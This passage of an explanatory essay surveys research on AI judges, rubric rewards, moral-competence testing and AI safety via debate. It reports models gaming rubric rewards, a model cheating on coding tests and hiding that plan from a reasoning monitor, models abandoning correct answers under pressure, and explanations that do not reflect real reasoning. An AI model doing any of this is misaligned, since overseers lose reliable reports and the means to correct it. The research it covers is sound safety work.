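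In one exchange, the simulated opponent said that photographs from space prove the earth is round. The AI debater, which was supposed to argue back, replied that photographs alone might not be enough, but that measurements at sea and the different stars visible from each hemisphere also show the earth is round. The reply was fluent, relevant and accurate, but the annotators failed it on all four standards because it agreed with the opponent. All six judges passed it on all four.

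The annotators' verdicts are not ground truth either. Miyaguchi and Johnston note that Quality combines several things a judge could check separately. Someone who defined Quality more narrowly might agree with the AI judges more often.

### Marking students' mathematics

We can be more certain that AI judges are wrong when they mark mathematics. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 high-school students' answers to exam problems, with experts' marks. Four AI judges received each problem, a reference solution and a mark scheme that gave points for each step. Their marks differed from the experts' by two points or more on 26% to 49% of the answers. A second human marker checked 50 answers and never differed by that much. With so few answers, the human's true rate could be as high as about 6%, which is still much lower than the AI judges' rates.

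The researchers examined 64 of the answers that Gemini 3 Pro had badly misgraded. In 26 of them, it misjudged how serious a mistake was, often by giving partial credit that the mark scheme didn't allow. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, such as a missing condition, and tended to accept reasoning that was roughly right.

All four judges graded language models' solutions more accurately than students' solutions to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro misgraded 13% of the models' solutions by two points or more, and 29% of the students'. The students' mistakes were more varied, and their next steps were harder for a language model to predict. Rewriting the students' answers in a different style didn't close the accuracy gap.

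Newer versions have since replaced all four judges and may mark better, but their errors would still be harder to confirm in essays. Mao and colleagues could see the errors because mathematics has an answer key. If an AI judge undervalued Ruth's essay because her argument was unusual, nobody could point to a reference solution to prove her right. A judge that forgives missing steps would also mark Daniel's essay too generously, and there would be no marked steps to expose the mistake.

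### When the grade becomes the goal

So far the judges have graded answers from models that weren't trained to get high scores from them. Developers also use judges' grades as rewards in training. The model writes several answers to a question, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over thousands of rounds, the model will learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly, including answers the judge scores highly by mistake.

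Human judges have the same problem. In 2024, researchers found that training a language model on people's approval made its answers more convincing without making them more correct. They could tell because the tasks had known answers. Those models are now old, but later work has found similar results with AI judges and rubrics.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions, using one AI judge to set the rewards and three stronger ones to check its grades. With a weak training judge, the model's rewards rose steadily, but its scores from the stronger judges improved much less. By the end of the medical training, all three stronger judges rejected the credit for 65% of the criteria on which the model had newly started earning points, up from 39% at the start. With a better training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

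Better judges were not enough, because the rubric was also flawed. After the medical training with the better judge, the stronger judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the points in the rubrics were for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only about 9% were for avoiding a fault. It's much harder to list all the ways an answer could mislead than to list what it should contain.

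In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised a small model's score on detailed medical rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, which doctors wrote mainly to check whether the answer gets the important decision right. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. A more elaborate training method from Zhou and colleagues, who had reported impressive rubric scores for it, did just as badly.

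The researchers edited the untrained model's answers and found they could predict the problem before any training. Naming an extra medical item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Under such a rubric, a model can raise its reward by naming more items, even if it omits the most important advice.

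One remedy is to group criteria so that an answer must meet every criterion in a group to earn any of the group's points. In the bus example, one group worth 11 points could require taking a position, explaining the funding and comparing other uses of the money. The other two positive criteria could form a second group worth 7. Even with the lenient judge, the empty answer would then get 7 points and the answer with an argument would keep its 11. In the medical experiment, grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. A fuller version of the method raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

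Two AI judges working without rubrics still preferred the trained model in creative writing and general dialogue, but they disagreed about science. AI judges produced nearly all of these results, including the scores on the doctors' criteria, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

Gaming is easiest to detect when researchers have a better judge than the one used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, measures gaming by grading the same answers with the training judge and a stronger model from another family, and checking whether the gap between their scores grows. The stronger model can also be wrong, and for the hardest philosophical questions there may be no stronger judge to use.

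### A ladder of philosophers

One proposal, which Bentham's Bulldog calls the escalating ladder, is to build better judges step by step. Human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, not on whether they reach conclusions the philosophers like, and developers use the grades to improve the AIs. Once the AIs are somewhat better than the philosophers, those AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after that.

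The plan assumes that people can recognise philosophy that is better than what they could write themselves. For example, it's easier to see that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher of the last century, reasoned well than to match his reasoning. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith also wants developers to use this gap between evaluating and producing, along with other methods.

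The premise is plausible for small steps, but the example of Parfit makes it look stronger than it is. Other philosophers spent decades testing his arguments, and a reader today benefits from their work. Someone grading a new essay by an AI has much less help. Grading can also be harder than solving for language models, which solve high-school mathematics almost perfectly but often misgrade students' attempts at it. The ladder's AI judges would at least be grading other AIs, and the models graded AI-written mathematics more accurately than students' work.

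Small errors could also add up. Suppose each generation's idea of good philosophy correlates at 0.95 with that of its graders, and each new departure is independent of the earlier ones. After ten generations, the correlation with the original human philosophers' standard would be about 0.60 (0.95^10). Some of the departures might be improvements, but the original philosophers couldn't easily tell which.

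Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several lines of AIs and trusting them where they converge. He admits they may not converge, because an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian could reason equally well from different starting points. Convergence would also be weak evidence if all the lines inherited the same mistake from their human graders or similar training text.

Carlsmith explains why such a mistake would be harder to find in philosophy than in most other fields. Researchers who can't check a forecast about the distant future can still check similar forecasts about next year. In ethics, they never get this kind of feedback. They can learn what philosophers come to agree on, but not whether the agreement is right. He also thinks ethics may have no objectively correct method, in which case the aim would be for AIs to reason in ways people would endorse on reflection.

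A further objection is that plausibility stops working as a test once an AI has been trained to sound plausible. If an argument still seems right after careful thought, we normally take that as some evidence that it is right, which makes sense when the writer was trying to find the truth. But if developers reward a model for every argument that graders find plausible, its arguments will seem plausible whether or not they are sound. People have also found many incompatible philosophies convincing, depending on where they started, so a mistaken argument can easily be persuasive.

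Defenders can reply that human philosophers also keep the arguments that seem right to them. But a philosopher is usually about as good at criticising arguments as at inventing them. A model that has become much better at writing arguments than its graders are at checking them could exploit unknown weaknesses in the graders. The ladder is meant to keep the graders' ability close to the model's, but this again depends on the graders recognising work better than their own.

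The alternative is to train the AI in some other way and use plausibility only afterwards, to find mistakes. Carl Shulman's plan would allow this, because developers would select AIs by their results in science, mathematics and forecasting. Philosophers could then read the selected AIs' arguments without having trained the AIs to please them. But if developers retrained the AI each time the philosophers found an argument implausible, they would soon be training it for plausibility again.

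## Can altered cases and follow-up questions expose imitation in a language model?

A philosopher who finds an AI's argument plausible can't tell from the text whether the AI worked the argument out or reproduced one from its training data. In a February 2026 *Nature* paper, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities called this the facsimile problem. They distinguish moral performance (giving morally appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of morally relevant considerations).

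The philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote the paper, described its proposals to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. Models have already been trained on the usual test questions and people's comments on the answers. Testers therefore need adversarial questions, which are new ones written to expose models that only appear competent. One example in the paper involves artificial insemination and a father who is also his child's half-brother, as would happen if a man donated sperm to his son. A model that matched this case to more familiar ones might condemn it as incest.

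A model can also pass such a test because the question was too easy, so testers need positive evidence of competence too. Haas and colleagues suggest varying many details of each question, some morally relevant and some not. For example, a competent model should judge that lying to your husband is usually wrong, but not if you are planning his surprise party, and its judgment shouldn't depend on whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday.

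### A street outside a school

The same method works for policy questions. Suppose cars injure about six children a year on the street outside a primary school. The council could close the street to cars at the start and end of the school day, and drivers would use a bypass where nobody walks. A tester asks a model whether the council should close the street, and the sensible answer is yes.

The tester then rewrites the question. One version calls the closure "a ban on motorists" and mentions the bypass before the injuries, which should not change the answer. Another removes the bypass, so drivers would pass a larger school, where engineers expect cars to injure 15 more children a year. That should reverse the answer.

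For an unfamiliar case, the tester invents a moon base where ore carts injure about six workers a year in the tunnel outside the canteen. The managers could close the tunnel at mealtimes and send the carts through an empty one. In a final version, the carts would go through the crowded sleeping quarters instead and injure 15 people. Three imaginary models answer as follows:

| | Original | Reworded | Past the larger school | Moon base, empty tunnel | Moon base, sleeping quarters |
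|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected answer | Close | Close | Keep open | Close | Keep open |
| Model A | Close | Close | Close | Close | Close |
| Model B | Close | Keep open | Keep open | Close | Keep open |
| Model C | Close | Close | Keep open | Close | Close |

Model A's answers don't account for where the traffic goes, and a tester who changed only the wording would not notice. Model B's answers seem to depend on the word "ban". Model C does well on the school case but not the moon base case, so it may have learned what people usually say about traffic near schools. Or it may have misunderstood the moon base case, which the tester can check by asking it to restate the facts.

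Since models' answers vary from run to run, the tester should ask each version of the question many times. If Model B changes its answer in 10 of 100 runs of the original question, 12 changes in 100 runs of the reworded one would be little evidence that the rewording had an effect.

Giving all five expected answers would be weak evidence that a model can reason. Coin tosses would produce them one time in 32, so the tester needs many sets of questions. A model could also pass by always choosing the option with fewer injuries. That rule works here but would fail if closing the street delayed ambulances and prevented only six grazed knees. The tester could add a version with ambulances, but can't anticipate every shortcut.

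On harder questions, where people disagree about the answer and about which facts should reverse it, the tester can start from the model's own reasons. If the model supports a road closure because drivers would use a bypass, it should change its answer or give another reason when the tester removes the bypass from the case.

Models often fail tests like these. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and short-answer form. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites an experiment in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Chen and colleagues found the opposite fault in the AI judges they tested, which usually kept their verdict when an edit changed the substance of a claim.

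### Finding the facts that matter

The question about the school street contains almost nothing irrelevant, so whoever wrote it has already done much of the work of deciding which facts matter. A real council would have to pick out the injuries and the bypass from months of letters, budgets and complaints about parking.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this help makes. In their first experiment, six language models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 moral cases. The cases came from published research and made the relevant facts obvious. For each case, the models and people listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Then 590 members of the public compared pairs of responses on each of these five tasks. No model did significantly worse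 than the human respondents on any task.

The second experiment used 12 new cases, adapted from unpublished stories, with the relevant facts among irrelevant details and without morally loaded words. Another 586 people judged the responses. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying the relevant features. Kilov and colleagues reported the results as scores on a statistical scale, which convert into the chance that a model's response would beat a person's:

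| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The differences are modest, although Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. Even Claude, which did worst, would have won about four in ten comparisons. Two models also did worse than people at weighting the features, but none did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

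The comparison favoured the people slightly, because the researchers picked the best of several human responses to each case but used each model's first response. The two experiments also used different raters and different human responses, and models may have seen the published cases in training, so we can't be sure that the difference in irrelevant detail caused the drop.

Another weakness is that the raters, who were members of the public, may not recognise better responses. In the second experiment, they didn't prefer professional philosophers' responses to those of ordinary people. Philosophers may be no better at responding to such cases, but if they are better and the raters didn't notice, the raters could also have missed real differences between models and people.

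All six models are old now, and Lazar, who worked on this study, has since taken a more favourable view of newer ones. He and Zhu re-examined MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should include. Leading models' analyses had covered only about 60–75% of those points. They objected that nobody had scored a human's analysis the same way. When they asked three leading models to write such lists themselves, the models' lists covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points.

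They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's rules allowed. After two AI models rewrote these criteria, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This is good evidence that the original scores were too low, but weaker evidence that the models reason well. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, produced lists that covered 81% of the philosophers' points, although its analyses scored only 54%, so a model may be able to list the considerations that usually matter with little ability to weigh them. The rewritten criteria also barely distinguish strong models from weak ones, since the small Qwen 3.5 9B scored 89.5 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model could do well on this task and still fail in a messier setting where it must find what matters for itself.

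Few researchers have tested whether models can find the relevant facts for themselves. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. By their count, only one gave models a raw stream of information from which they had to extract the relevant details. They compare the usual approach to doing 99% of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1%. Only three papers tested whether models could tell when they needed more information.

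Three quarters of the papers in the survey compared models' judgments with a reference answer, often the opinions of people recruited online. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. They would rather ask whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. Only 10 papers had tested whether verdicts were reasonable in this sense, while 28 had tested consistency. The survey misses much recent work because its searches ended in July 2025 and the number of papers had been doubling about every 14 months.

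### Standing firm and giving way

Daniel struggles with follow-up questions because he has to work out answers he didn't prepare. A language model can always produce a reply, so an examiner needs to check whether it changes its answers for good reasons. A model that drops a sound answer whenever someone objects is no more useful than one that never revises its answers.

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, tested whether two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, would keep right answers and correct wrong ones when challenged. The models answered 327 questions with known answers, read a case against their answer from each of 17 challengers, mostly other language models, and answered again. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen finished with the right answer 53% of the time and Gemma 25%. When the model was wrong and the challenger right, the figures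 were 84% and 93%. The second pair of figures alone would make the models look open to correction, but they also often gave up right answers when the challenger was wrong.

When Qwen was trained only to answer correctly, its first answers improved from 68% to 71% correct over one training run, but the share of correct answers it gave up when challenged rose from 32% to 39%.

Abbasloo and Cheng then trained the models to argue with themselves. The model answers a question, writes the strongest case it can against its answer, rules on whether that case is right and gives a final answer. The training rewards correct answers and correct rulings. The results changed as follows:

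| | Kept a right answer against a wrong challenge | Replaced a wrong answer after a right challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 53% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 89% | 53% |
| Gemma-2 9B, before | 25% | 93% |
| Gemma-2 9B, after | 90% | 55% |

The trained models gave way less often even when the challenger was right, so some of the improvement came from a general tendency to keep their original answers. But they also became better at telling good challenges from bad ones. Before training, the odds that Qwen would adopt the challenger's side were 6 times as high when the challenger was right as when it was wrong. After training, they were 9 times as high. For Gemma, this ratio rose from about 5 to 11.

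To check whether the models had also reasoned about the challenges, the researchers gave transcripts to three AI judges, which graded whether the revised answers showed genuine reasoning without knowing which answers were correct. In all 121 cases where an untrained model had abandoned a right answer, the judges found that it had merely conceded or repeated the challenge. They reached the same verdict on about half of the 89 cases where a model had corrected a wrong answer. So a model that corrects a wrong answer may only have conceded to a challenger who happened to be right.

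In 20% of the cases where a model kept its correct answer, the judges found no genuine reasoning. Abbasloo and Cheng warn against reading too much into the other 80%. An empty concession is easy to recognise, but the judges saw only the visible text, so they could not "separate a well-reasoned synthesis from a well-presented one" when a model defended its answer.

### Defending a view when nobody knows the answer

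That study used answer keys for both training and its main measurements. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) questioned nine models about 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferable answer. They used the philosopher Douglas Walton's catalogue of common types of argument and the critical questions for each.

Suppose a model defends closing the school street by pointing to its consequences. The critical questions include how likely those consequences are and whether others count against the closure. An AI judge identifies the type of argument and adapts the questions to the case, for example by asking how many drivers would use the bypass. The model answers, and two AI judges grade whether its claims are believable, relevant and sufficient to support its conclusion. The model can reach any conclusion it can defend.

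Seven of the nine models failed at least one criterion in only 1–13% of their defences, while Llama 3.3 did so in 51% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 55%. The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases. Assuming each judge failed about 18% of the defences, which was the overall rate, their kappa was roughly 0.65, which is good by the standards of human referees.

Models rarely contradicted themselves. When they failed, they had usually hedged with words like "might" and "could" until their claims no longer supported the conclusion. Henselmans and colleagues admit that their criteria can't distinguish justified hedging from evasion. Claude's high failure rate could therefore mean that it argues badly, or that it concedes good points that other models dismiss.

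The researchers conclude that these models are not imitators whose arguments collapse when someone challenges a step. That seems right, but a better imitator could still pass the test. The critical questions are standard in the literature on argument, and the dilemmas come from a public collection, so the models may have read similar questions with good replies. Nobody asked follow-up questions about the models' replies, and those are the hardest part of an oral exam to prepare for.

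A model may also defend a verdict without sticking to it. Henselmans and colleagues report that the same models failed tests of whether their moral verdicts were coherent when they had to act. A related paper, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), proposes testing for this kind of coherence without using human judgments as the standard.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A model could answer every question well and still give reasons that played no part in its conclusion. None of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested whether a model's moral verdicts were based on the justifications it gave. Researchers have tested this more often on questions with known answers, as in the experiments with planted answers.

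Henselmans and colleagues compared the reasoning eight models wrote before reaching a verdict with the justifications they gave afterwards. The types of argument differed between the two in 20–42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the earlier reasoning but 16% of the justifications. Someone who read only the justifications would think consequences mattered more to the models' decisions than the earlier reasoning suggests.

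Some of this difference may come from the AI judge that classified the arguments, since many arguments could fit more than one type. For Claude and Gemini, the researchers had only the developer's summary of the reasoning. GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted, so they had to leave it out of the comparison. Even the full text of a model's reasoning may not describe the internal process that led to its verdict.

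A model's choices can also conflict with what it writes. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models, whatever their size, overwhelmingly used the language that psychologists associate with the most mature stages of moral development. Some of them chose actions that didn't match their justifications. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests, but doesn't prove, that models learn the language during training without the development that normally goes with it.

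Harvard's Ash Center describes research in which models called tragic choices difficult but then resolved them almost identically every time. People who are undecided choose more or less at random. The researchers accuse the models of shedding "crocodile tears". That may be too harsh, because a person can also find a choice painful and make it the same way every time. But a reader who assumed the models were undecided because they said a choice was difficult would predict their choices badly.

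Training can make written reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on coding tasks. It sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and its written reasoning often revealed the plan. When the researchers penalised reasoning that a second model had flagged as cheating, the model learned to hide its intentions but still often cheated. To anyone monitoring only the reasoning, the penalty would have seemed much more effective than it was. The researchers advise developers against strongly pressuring a model's written reasoning in this way.

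If developers penalised a model whenever its reasoning for an essay showed that it had picked a conclusion first and looked for arguments later, the model might likewise keep doing this but stop showing it. An examiner can learn more by changing the case. If the model says it would close the school street only because of the bypass, but gives the same answer without the bypass, the stated reason wasn't decisive. The word "only" matters because a model with two reasons that were each sufficient could rightly keep its answer after one was removed.

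### People do it too

People also give reasons that didn't produce their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them.

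In an experiment published in 2012, Lars Hall and colleagues secretly reversed two of each participant's answers to a questionnaire about moral issues, then asked them to explain their views. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had originally said.

A model that misdescribes its reasoning may still be able to reason, since these experiments suggest that most people misdescribe theirs too. The experiments don't make a model's explanations more trustworthy, but they do suggest that we may trust people's explanations too much.

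Stated reasons can be useful even if they don't describe how someone reached a conclusion. Snoswell and colleagues argue that a justification helps people cooperate when it expresses considerations the speaker would also treat as binding in similar cases. If Ruth tells a council meeting that children's safety matters more than drivers' convenience, her neighbours can remind her of it when the council debates a lower speed limit outside her own house. A model usually has no record of earlier conversations, so nobody can assume it will apply the same principle in a new one. Testers can check by using the reasons a model gives in one set of cases to predict its answers in another.

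## Does it help a judge to hear two AI models argue?

If a model knows much more than its examiner, it may give a bad answer whose weak point the examiner never asks about. Another model with the same knowledge would be more likely to find it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) therefore proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge who knows less than either of them.

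In the proposed debate, two AI models each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information, and developers would train both models to win. The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because a liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one point where the story fails.

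The judge can check one small part of the argument instead of the whole. For example, if a model claims there are 78,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are really 78,498, the opponent can ask how many are in each half of the range. If the two counts add up to 78,000, at least one of them is wrong, so the opponent picks a half with a wrong count and asks the same question about it. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

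### A debate about July 1914

Arguments about history are harder to divide cleanly. Suppose two models debate whether a clear British warning on 26 July 1914 would have prevented the war, with Pro arguing that it would have and Con that it wouldn't.

Pro begins by saying that the German chancellor tried to restrain Austria once he learned that Britain might fight. A judge who knows little about the crisis would probably side with Pro at this point. Con replies that the chancellor sent his telegrams in the early hours of 30 July and Austria didn't back down. Pro answers that Austria had declared war on Serbia two days before, so an earlier warning would have had a better chance. Con then says that on 30 July the head of the German army urged Austria to mobilise against Russia, so the generals were working against the chancellor even after he knew Britain might fight.

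The judge can check all of this. If Pro denied that the general had sent such a message, Con could produce it and win. But Pro can accept the message and argue that on 26 July the chancellor could still have overruled the generals. Con says he couldn't, and the judge has nothing left to look up. The debate has uncovered an assumption behind Pro's case that the judge might not have found alone, but the judge still has to decide whether to believe it. Irving and colleagues recognise this limit in a simpler case, where two debaters argue about a coin toss and nobody reveals the coin. They would let a debater win by arguing that the answer can't be known, as long as the opponent can't show otherwise.

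Their rules also let a debater win by refuting just one of the opponent's points. That works for a proof, which fails if any step fails, but historians often combine many weak pieces of evidence. Suppose Pro has ten independent pieces of evidence, each 1.5 times as likely to exist if the warning would have worked as if it wouldn't. If Pro's claim starts at even odds, the ten pieces together make it 98.3% likely. If Con discredits one, the claim is still 97.5% likely, but a judge following the rule would declare Con the winner. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, but say that only experiments can show whether this works.

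### Judges who couldn't see the evidence

In their first experiment, Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. Without that rule, the honest player won 74.4% of the time.

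Researchers then tried debates in words. Two early studies with human debaters found that short debates didn't help judges answer reading comprehension questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) did find a benefit from longer debates about stories that the judges couldn't read at all.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also found that debate helped judges, this time with language models as debaters. Two models read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and quotations, and a program checked the quotations against the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw no debate. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

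The researchers also tested a single adviser, a model that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. With an adviser, human judges were right 78% of the time and AI judges 54%. When the researchers made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing, AI judges became more accurate with debaters but less accurate with advisers. This is the best evidence for debate, because it suggests that persuasive skill helps the truthful side more when an opponent argues back.

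But much of the benefit came from the checked quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. In the debate about 1914, a program could check quotations from the telegrams, but not the claim about what the chancellor could have done.

### Judges who could

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. AI judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser on every type of task, but the adviser was easy to beat because it was wrong half the time. Whether debate beat letting the judge answer alone depended on the task.

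On reading questions, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though judges did even better when they could read the article themselves. On questions where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate helped little or not at all. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, it did worse after a debate than on its own.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge who can see everything. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less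 when there was a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Most of the benefit came from a single independent criticism, so the exchange of replies that distinguishes a debate from a review added little on these tasks.

### Questions on which people disagree

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge whether specific claims about it were true. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates between two copies of GPT-4o, but was almost unchanged after advice from a single adviser, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups, so it also helped people whose existing views leaned the wrong way.

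In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about little-known technologies before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Some of the gain from debate may not be real, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and would probably have moved closer to 50% if they had ignored the debate and guessed again.

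AI judges gained less. With no beliefs assigned in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. None of the three small open models improved significantly.

Although people disagree about COVID-19, the researchers could score their judges because experts had checked the claims against journal articles. Nearly every experiment on debate depends on a similar answer key. The experiments show that debate can help a judge who lacks information that someone else has, but they don't show that it helps a judge recognise good reasoning about a question nobody can answer.

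An earlier study by Carro, Mester and colleagues, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025), came closer to testing this. The researchers first asked four models for their own views on moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, and kept only the questions on which a model's answer did not change with rewording. The models then debated 145 questions, with a less capable model as the judge. The judge sided more often with a model defending its own view. But when another AI judge compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated the ones against that model's own view as clearer and more relevant.

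Carro and colleagues take the first result as evidence that lying convincingly is hard. It could also mean that the judge shared the debaters' views, since language models learn from similar text. When the two sides spoke simultaneously, the judge chose the same side of a question about 84% of the time, whichever models were arguing. That side may usually have had the better arguments, or the judge may have favored it largely regardless of the debate. With an answer key, the researchers could at least have checked whether the judge was right.

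### What if the better persuader wins?

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. Since then, AI has become better than expert humans at persuading people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and people could change participants' minds about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours researching them. The AI systems still moved participants 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale.

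The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Listeners who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had made things up.

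This is a serious problem for anyone who judges reasoning by how convincing it is. It may be less serious in a debate with a strict word limit, such as Khan and colleagues' 150 words per turn, because neither side can overwhelm the judge with claims. Hackenburg's listeners also heard only one side. Defenders of debate can reply that two copies of the same model are equally persuasive, so the judge should end up deciding on the merits.

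But equal skill doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the chance that the right side wins is

1 / (1 + e^−(m + s))

where m is the advantage of having the right answer and s is the right side's advantage in skill. If m is 1 and the debaters are equally skilled, so that s is 0, the right side wins 73% of the time. A wrong side with enough extra skill to make s equal to −1 reduces this to 50%, which is the danger that balance removes. However, if the wrong answer is more appealing, perhaps because it flatters the judge, m could be −0.5. The right side would then win only 38% of the time, even though the debaters are equally skilled.

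So the reply works only if m is positive. Khan and Kenton and their colleagues both found that debaters did better when they argued for the right answer, so m was positive in their experiments. In Khan's experiment this advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive, but in Kenton's there was no clear trend outside the reading tasks. Both teams could measure the advantage only because they knew the right answers, so nobody knows whether m is positive for a question about 1914 or about justice.

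### Does an opponent cancel out rhetoric?

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether having an opponent protects judges from rhetorical tricks. In each debate, based on one of four detective stories, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, the researchers had a model rewrite one side's speeches to exploit a common bias, for example by adding jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a culprit. The rewriting moved their verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the trick, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

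This shows that hearing the other side isn't enough to protect a judge. But the opponent's speeches stayed the same in every version, so the opponent couldn't point out the fallacy or translate the jargon. The two sides also never used tricks at the same time, as two equally trained models might. Readers who correctly identified which side used the trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so an opponent who exposed the trick might reduce its effect.

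Speaking order can also give one of two equal debaters an advantage. Liu and colleagues' readers were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. However, each story had a fixed speaking order, so the two figures come from different stories, some of which may have been harder. In the experiment on moral questions, the AI judge favoured whoever spoke last. Researchers can reduce this problem by having both sides write at the same time and showing the judge each debate in both orders.

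A harder problem arises when a debater on the wrong side makes an argument so long and complicated that the opponent can't find a short reply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and describes how it came up in earlier debates between people. It could easily happen in philosophy, where a mistake may lie in a word whose meaning shifts over several pages. Giving both sides equally skilled debaters wouldn't help, because they may both be unable to say where the mistake is.

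Most of these experiments used models not trained to win debates, so they can't show what such training would do. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training models through debate made them less likely to earn rewards by exploiting flaws in an AI judge's grading. But Carro and colleagues' 2026 paper cites an experiment in which training made debaters more accurate at mathematics and also taught them to exploit the judge.

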